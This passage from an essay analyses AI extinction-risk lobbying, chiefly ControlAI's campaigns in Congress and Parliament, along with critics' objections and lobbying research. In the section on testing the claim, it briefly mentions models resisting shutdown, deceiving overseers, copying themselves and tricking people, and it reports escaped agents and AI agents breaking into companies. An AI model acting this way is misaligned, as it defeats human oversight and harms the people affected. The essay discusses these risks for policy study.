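| 1% | Stops | 0 | +8.9 |
| 1% | Builds | −10.9 | −1 |
| 20% | Stops | 0 | −12 |
| 20% | Builds | −28 | −20 |

If the risk of human extinction from AI is 1%, the United States should build advanced AI regardless of what China does, and Trump's position makes sense. At 20%, it should build only if China does. The threshold is about 9%, slightly below the figure Evan Hubinger gave. Above that level, neither country would gain by cheating on an agreement, so it would hold as long as each could check that the other was complying.

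ControlAI replies that its ban would also bind China and non-state groups. This reply is sound if the risk is high and inspections work, but it gives little support to an American pause that begins before any agreement, as in the Sanders and Casar bill. Stopping alone could still be the better choice if racing itself made extinction much more likely. In the example, the race would have to raise the risk from 20% to more than 28%.

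So an advocate who wants to answer Michael has to persuade him about the risk first, and then about inspections.

### Would rules entrench the largest companies?

Dossier accuses Amodei and Altman of wanting a cartel. It argues that small firms couldn't afford to comply with safety rules, so the rules would protect the leading companies from competition. Vance made the same argument more briefly with the phrase "Trojan horse."

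The objection that regulation favours large, established companies has some force against licensing. Suppose that a licence costs $20 million in staff, tests and legal fees. A company with sales of $50 billion could easily afford it, but a start-up might close. Companies that have already trained a powerful model would also benefit from any delay that stopped others from catching up.

Advocates answer that their bills apply only above a high threshold of computing power. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model or trains a small one would never reach the 10^26 operations in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, and a firm with the money for such a large training run could also afford an audit. This answers most of the objection, but a firm that publishes its model's weights would have a harder problem, because it would be responsible for a model it can't recall.

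The objection that regulation would hurt small competitors is weak against a ban on superintelligence, because no company would be allowed to build it. It is also odd that Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia are among those raising this objection, since they are very large companies themselves.

### Can anyone test the claim?

Heidy Khlaaf complains that nobody could disprove the extinction claim. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon goes further, saying that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence may be fine in a debate but laws need a "chain of physical evidence". In Scripps News he notes that recipes for chemical weapons are on the internet, but that controls on materials still stop nearly everyone from making the weapons.

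Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, whose controls aren't connected to the public internet. She notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to arrive on a USB drive. Her example shows that isolation makes an attack harder but can fail when a person carries something across the gap, and the advocates' scenarios often involve an AI that tricks a person.

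Nate Soares of MIRI thinks such details are irrelevant. He argues that an AI that could improve itself would find methods humans haven't imagined, and wouldn't need to steal nuclear weapons because it could build its own or something better. Even without hating anyone, an AI that wanted more computers and didn't care about people might reshape the world in ways they couldn't survive.

That reply explains why he can't name the method, but it also strengthens the critics' complaint, because no obstacle Xing describes could count against the claim. Advocates do better when they divide the claim into parts. Researchers can test whether models resist shutdown, deceive their overseers or copy themselves, and whether companies notice. The Hugging Face attack was an unplanned test of the last point, and OpenAI took about a week to notice. Sceptics could then say which results would change their minds.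 Researchers can't test the final step, from an AI that nobody controls to the death of everyone, so it will remain a matter of judgement.

Congress often acts on judgements. Sanger and Volz recall the "1 percent doctrine" of Vice President Dick Cheney, who held after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that even a remote chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon required action. Advocates should be careful with that precedent, because the same thinking helped lead the United States into the Iraq War. A small chance of disaster is a good reason to look for evidence, and testing frontier models is a much less burdensome way to get it than a ban.

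### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Critics on the left are often as hostile to AI companies as Sanders is, but they distrust warnings of extinction because the companies' own leaders make them. Lennard notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk issued their warnings just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. She thinks it hardly matters whether the executives are sincere, since the warnings are convenient for them either way.

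The AI Now Institute studies how AI affects workers and the public. In June 2025 it accused AI companies of "pushing out shiny objects" to distract from their weak business prospects while they sought subsidies and government contracts (Goldman, 2025, *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*). It also said that AI is used on people as well as by them. A treaty on superintelligence would not help the people AI is used on.

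Advocates reply that Congress can deal with both extinction risk and AI's other harms, and events in autumn 2026 support them. Extinction was getting more attention than ever, yet voters in dozens of places restricted data centres in November, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia raised both concerns in his victory speech, attacking technology magnates who build bunkers while warning that their product could end humanity.

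The critics have a better case against ControlAI in particular, because residents fighting a data centre can expect no help from it, even though they are angry at the same companies.

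## What the lobbying changed and what events changed

ControlAI began briefing Congress in mid-2025, and by September 2026 dozens of members were proposing rules for AI. The briefings may have contributed, but other events in the same period could have influenced even members who had never met a lobbyist. AI agents broke into real companies, researchers at leading laboratories warned of extinction, voters turned against data centres, and both parties campaigned in an election.

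### Five explanations

The five possible causes should have left different evidence. If lobbying was responsible, members would have changed gradually, and those the groups had briefed would have changed most. A sudden warning from an insider should have affected briefed and unbriefed members at about the same time.

| Possible cause | When members would change | Who would change most | What they would talk about |
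|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Gradually from mid-2025 | Members the groups had briefed, in both parties | Extinction and superintelligence |
| Security incidents | After OpenAI's disclosures in summer 2026 | Members on security committees | Escaped agents and cyberattacks |
| Insiders' warnings | Within days of 8 September 2026 | Anyone who follows the news, briefed or not | Extinction, citing researchers |
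| Voters' hostility to AI | Gradually, as local disputes spread | Members whose districts are fighting data centres | Electricity bills, jobs and children |
| The election | Before 3 November, then less | Democrats and members in close races | The other party's failure to act |

The insiders' warnings seem to best explain the rush of proposals in September. The Hindustan Times reported that concern in both parties rose that week because of Jacob Coxon's resignation message, and a team as small as ControlAI's could not have briefed dozens of members in three days. The security incidents probably determined much of what members then asked for, since most of their letters were about cyberattacks, weapons and escaped agents.

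Advocates and worried scientists are the most likely reason that Sanders and a few allies took up the risk of extinction. Sanders had been citing FLI's texts since March and held his panel on extinction in April, so his interest predates the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon's warning can't explain the bill to ban superintelligence, because Sanders and Casar announced it five days before Coxon resigned. ControlAI advised on the bill.

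Voters' hostility gave members a reason to regulate AI, but little reason to mention extinction, which the public ranks last among its worries about it. The election explains why so many more Democrats than Republicans attacked Speaker Johnson. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, went further and called the demands for regulation "naked political activism", the Hindustan Times reported. But Sanders, Casar and Ansari continued after their side won, which they would have had little reason to do if the demands had been only political activism.

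Lobbying and events can also work together. A shock makes members of Congress want to act quickly, and an advocate with a draft bill can then influence what they do. In that case, the effect of lobbying would show up more in the wording of bills than in the number of speeches.

### The British evaluation

The most detailed attempt to measure ControlAI's results concerns Britain. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 lawmakers who had signed the group's campaign statement by 5 May. About three advisers had worked on the outreach for a period the evaluators put at sixteen months.

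They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which they chose for variety. For each one they estimated how fast it gained supporters, how many staff worked on Parliament, and what advantages it had at the start, such as celebrity backers or founders who already knew MPs. ControlAI was the only campaign with none of the advantages they listed. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient of the nine.

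Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors; neither recruited parliamentarians. The rates below for the other six campaigns come from the evaluators' figures, with a separate column for members of the House of Commons.

| Campaign | Aim | Supporters per year | MPs per year | Supporters per adviser per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
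| ControlAI | Rules for the most powerful AI | 94 | About 35 | 31 |
| The Big Ask (2005) | A binding climate law | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | A climate and nature bill | 45 | 35 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Opposing net zero policies | 17 | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Environmental principles | 9 | 9 | 2–3 |
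| Results UK (1986) | International development | 9 | Not given | 1–2 |

ControlAI does well in this comparison, but less remarkably than the evaluators suggest. Of its 125 supporters, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and about 46 in the House of Lords. It recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and at less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. The evaluators say that briefings gained more supporters per adviser than Zero Hour's pressure from constituents. By their figures, that is true only if Zero Hour had more than about 1.4 advisers, but they put the number at one to two.

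The rate also depends on the starting date. The evaluators start counting in December 2024, but García Martínez writes that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking for their support in September 2024. Over the 20 months from that September, it gained 75 supporters a year, or 25 per adviser. Comparing a campaign's first months with the Conservative Environment Network's fifteen-year average is also a little unfair, because the network could recruit from only one party and presumably signed up its most willing members early.

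The evaluators took their figures for ControlAI from its impact report, its website and conversations with its staff. The evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed all of this and asked readers for criticism. An outsider can check the number of signatures fairly easily, but would find it much harder to check how many advisers ControlAI had, how many meetings they held or why each lawmaker signed.

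Some lawmakers may have signed without needing to be persuaded in a meeting. The evaluators report at least 160 meetings and say 48.5% of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. If there were about 160 meetings, each with a different lawmaker, briefings would account for at most 78 of the 125 signatures. The rest presumably came from lawmakers who signed by email or had decided to sign before the meeting. The evaluators estimate that constituents' emails explain only five to ten of these, so colleagues and news coverage may have had more influence than the number of briefings suggests.

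### Did support snowball?

García Martínez says that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because nobody wanted to be among the first to take a position that might look foolish. The number then rose steadily to 40 or 50, after which it grew faster. Supporters introduced her to colleagues, more voters wrote to their MPs, and hesitant lawmakers could see people they trusted on the list.

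This is plausible, since politicians often take their lead from colleagues. But the totals ControlAI has published don't show growth continuing to speed up. The group had at least 110 supporters by the end of January 2026, according to Miotti, and 125 in early May. That is fewer than five new supporters a month, compared with nearly eight during the period Miotti's report covers.

ControlAI may have moved its staff to other work, such as parliamentary debates and its campaigns abroad. It may also have been running out of lawmakers who were easy to persuade. Publishing the date of each signature would help show which explanation is right.

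García Martínez also acknowledges two outside influences: the spread of harms such as sexualised deepfakes and the speed at which AI was entering daily life. Both increased over the same period, so they could have caused some of the faster growth.

### What a signature is worth

The evaluators rate ControlAI's request as fairly demanding because lawmakers who sign its statement are publicly calling for specific, somewhat controversial regulation of a technically complex subject. But the government had already promised the only policy in the statement. Signing is harder than joining a parliamentary group on international development, but easier than voting against one's party.

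Support drops off quickly when the next step takes more effort. By spring 2026, ControlAI had counted only 21 public declarations about the danger by British lawmakers it had briefed. In March, eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it when the evaluators wrote. This is still progress for a group that started with no contacts in Parliament. The Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act, and the People's Pledge, which contributed to the Brexit referendum, achieved more, but both had large public movements behind them.

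The evaluators admit that they don't know how many of the 125 would have reached similar views without ControlAI. They argue that the group must have been the main cause, because parliamentarians outside Britain had not acknowledged the extinction risk as strongly. This is reasonable evidence that ControlAI caused the signatures, but weaker evidence that it caused the beliefs, because few legislators sign a statement unless somebody gives them one to sign. Senator Blumenthal raised human extinction at a hearing in 2023, and Representative Tokuda did much the same in June 2025, though nobody was collecting their signatures.

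### From Westminster to Washington

Lobbying will probably achieve less in Congress than it did in Britain, partly because British peers don't face voters and American lawmakers rely much more on staff to decide whom they meet.

British backbenchers have little say in which laws pass, because the government usually has a majority and decides most of what Parliament votes on. So a backbencher can support a statement without expecting to vote soon on the policy it calls for. Members of Congress have more individual power, which makes their support more useful and gives lobbyists more reason to compete for it.

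ControlAI also mostly met backbenchers and peers, with whom it may have had less competition from industry than it would have had with ministers. The evaluators found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and only about one between a minister and ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Britain does not disclose MPs' meetings, so companies may have lobbied backbenchers heavily too. In the United States, the same companies lobby Congress directly.

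Membership of the Conservative Environment Network fell from over 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservative Party's defeat in 2024. Lobbyists in Washington have reason to recruit in both parties, since either one can lose dozens of seats in a single election. ControlAI has recruited across parties in Britain, but in Congress the only sponsors of a ban so far are Democrats and an independent who votes with them.

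Results in Canada suggest that the method can work outside Britain, but Canada, like Britain, has a parliamentary system and far less money in its elections than the United States. The evaluators left the American campaign out of their comparison because it was at an earlier stage.

### How often lobbying works

Political scientists have struggled to measure the effect of lobbying because groups tend to lobby and give money to politicians who already agree with them. Those politicians might have voted the same way without being lobbied.

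Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, dealt with part of the problem by choosing issues at random. They picked organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each what they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, many of them obscure, which they followed for about four years.

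Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten of the issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. ControlAI has been lobbying Congress for less than eighteen months, so the lack of a law is weak evidence of whether its method works. Lobbying lasted at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues, which is worrying for people who think superintelligence could arrive sooner than that.

Where policy had changed after four years, major changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. An advocate might see nothing happen for years and then get most of what they want in a few months. This gives some support to ControlAI's hope of a sudden shift, though the issues studied were mostly ordinary domestic ones, and none was a worldwide ban on a technology.

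Money had little to do with who won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of issues, about the same as chance. One reason is that rich and poor groups often work on the same side. Another is that a well-funded push for change tends to bring out well-funded opponents. Having committee leaders or senior officials as allies was a slightly better predictor of success than spending.

Baumgartner and colleagues allow that money can help. The side seeking change succeeded on five of the twelve issues where it had far more resources than the defenders of existing policy. Where the defenders had a similar advantage, policy changed on only one issue in seven. But these results count against ControlAI's expectation of little organised opposition. The AI industry already has super PACs and hundreds of lobbyists, and a serious chance of a ban would give it a reason to use them.

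### Getting in the door

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether political donations help people get meetings. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 congressional offices in one party to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described them as donors, while the emails to the other 127 called them constituents.

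The two groups got meetings about equally often, at 48% and 43% of offices, but the "donors" saw the member or the chief of staff at 12.5% of offices (eight) and the "constituents" at only 2.4% (three). Although these counts are small, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times.

Volunteers who visit Congress to talk about extinction can therefore expect to meet a junior aide. ControlAI's record looks better. By April 2026 it had met members themselves at between 17% and 20% of the offices it had briefed, while CREDO's constituents met members in about 5% of their meetings and its donors in 16%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CREDO gave up after two emails and ControlAI keeps trying for longer.

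Kalla and Broockman could say little about whether the meetings changed anyone's position. Only nine members cosponsored the chemical bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups. Several of the nine members' offices had never answered the emails. A campaigner who credits briefings for every new cosponsor will sometimes count one who would have signed anyway.

In a study closer to ControlAI's briefings, *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, testing whether lobbyists' expertise changed the positions lawmakers took in public. They found no evidence that it did. This is a problem for the theory that lawmakers mainly need someone to inform them. ControlAI could reply that state legislators already know something about most bills, whereas many of the people it briefs have never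 heard of the extinction risk. That may well be right, but it would need to be tested.

The evidence for contact from voters is more encouraging. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports a 2011 experiment in Michigan on a bill that required schools to have policies against bullying. A health charity phoned voters, told them about a boy who had killed himself after an assault, and offered to connect them to their state legislator. Bergan and Cole had randomly assigned legislators to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65 over two weeks.

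Legislators in the groups assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party, gender or margin of victory.

A good local PauseAI group could arrange twenty-two calls, but they might have less effect on Congress. A state legislator represents far fewer people than a member of Congress, there was little other campaigning on the Michigan bill, and no industry was spending millions to defeat it. The calls also came just before a vote. Advocates might get more from their supporters by asking them to call when a committee is about to vote than by having them send form letters all year.

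### ControlAI's odds

ControlAI told donors that it had about a 10% chance of securing an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. It said these figures came mostly from gut feeling, and it listed the main obstacles it had considered. They amount to six things that have to go right:

1. The group keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
2. Its cautious estimates, such as the number of views each advertising dollar buys, prove correct.
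3. Its methods work at a budget of $50 million, and it can keep raising that much.
4. Extinction risk becomes one of the ten most important issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments that support a ban understand the danger well enough to avoid ineffective measures.
6. The United States, China and other major powers join and enforce the ban, or the countries that join are strong enough to deter the rest.

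If all six are necessary, the total probability is the product of each one's chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. If each has a 68% chance, the total is about 10%. At 82% each, it is about 30%, and at 50% each, it is under 2%.

Even if the first five steps each had an 80% chance, which is generous, the sixth would need a 31% chance to reach ControlAI's figure. That seems too high while the American president opposes binding rules. But the September warnings made the fourth step more likely than it was when ControlAI wrote in April.

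Donors also need to know how likely a ban would be without their money, and ControlAI gave no figure for that. Suppose AI accidents and public anger would create a 6% chance of a ban anyway. If the chance with ControlAI's full budget were 10%, then $50 million a year would buy four percentage points, not ten. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone might pay that much for even one point. The same reasoning would justify funding almost any plan whose backers can name a percentage, so donors still have good reason to ask where the percentage came from.

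One reader of the appeal thought ControlAI was enormously overestimating its chances and asked whether it had a record of successful forecasts. The reader added that if it didn't, now was the best time to start building one. This is good advice and would take little effort to follow. For example, ControlAI could forecast how many members will cosponsor the reintroduced ban by the end of 2027 and publish the result whether or not the forecast was right.

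Another reader objected that Congress as a whole was behaving no more sensibly than before, even though several people in the discussion had found individual politicians more sensible in conversation than they expected. That would mean the process that turns conversations into policy is worse than expected. Politicians may also be just as reassuring to the next visitor, who wants the opposite.

ControlAI partly addresses this by asking politicians for public declarations, which they can't easily deny later. Politicians still risk little by speaking publicly when no vote is coming, and Congress has not yet voted on superintelligence.

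### A test that would settle more

ControlAI presumably knows which members it had briefed before Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. An outside researcher could get that list in confidence and record what every member of Congress said and did about superintelligence in the months before and after the resignation. The people judging each statement should not know which members had been briefed.

Suppose the researcher found these shares of members speaking publicly about extinction. The numbers are invented.

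| Members | Before 8 September | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefed by ControlAI | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Not briefed | 4% | 24% | 20 points |

The 20-point rise among unbriefed members would be an estimate of the effect of the news alone. The extra ten points among briefed members might be the effect of the briefings. The researcher could check the other explanations in the same way, by recording whether each member sat on a security committee, faced a close race or had a data centre dispute in their state or district.

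The word "might" is necessary because members interested enough to accept a meeting would probably have reacted more strongly to Coxon anyway. Other groups may also have briefed some of the "unbriefed" members. If ControlAI had met only 18 members by September, chance could move the result by about 23 points in either direction. Comparing the roughly 90 briefed offices with the rest would reduce that margin to about 11 points, which is still larger than the effect in the example.

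ControlAI could run a better test when the new Congress begins in January 2027. It could pair all 535 members with colleagues of similar politics and seniority, and invite only one member of each pair, chosen at random, to a briefing during the first few months. A researcher would then compare all the invited members, including those who declined, with those who were not invited. This would avoid the bias that arises when members who are already interested choose to attend. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used field experiments to study how staff briefings and colleagues' cues affect legislators' positions, so such an experiment is practical.

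The test's ability to detect an effect would depend on how many members accepted a briefing. With about 267 members in each half, the margin of error would be roughly seven percentage points. If a third of those invited accepted, and a briefing made them 12 points more likely to speak out, the two halves would differ by only four points, and the test would probably miss the effect. If briefings worked as well as ControlAI's British figures suggest, with about half of those briefed later giving public support, the difference at the same acceptance rate would be around 16 points and easy to detect.

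Members would also talk to each other. If support spreads between colleagues as García Martínez describes, some of the uninvited half would hear the argument second-hand, and the test would understate the effect of the briefings. To detect this, the researcher could check whether uninvited members changed more when they shared a committee with several invited ones. The test would hardly slow ControlAI down, because it doesn't have enough staff to brief everyone at once and has to choose an order anyway.
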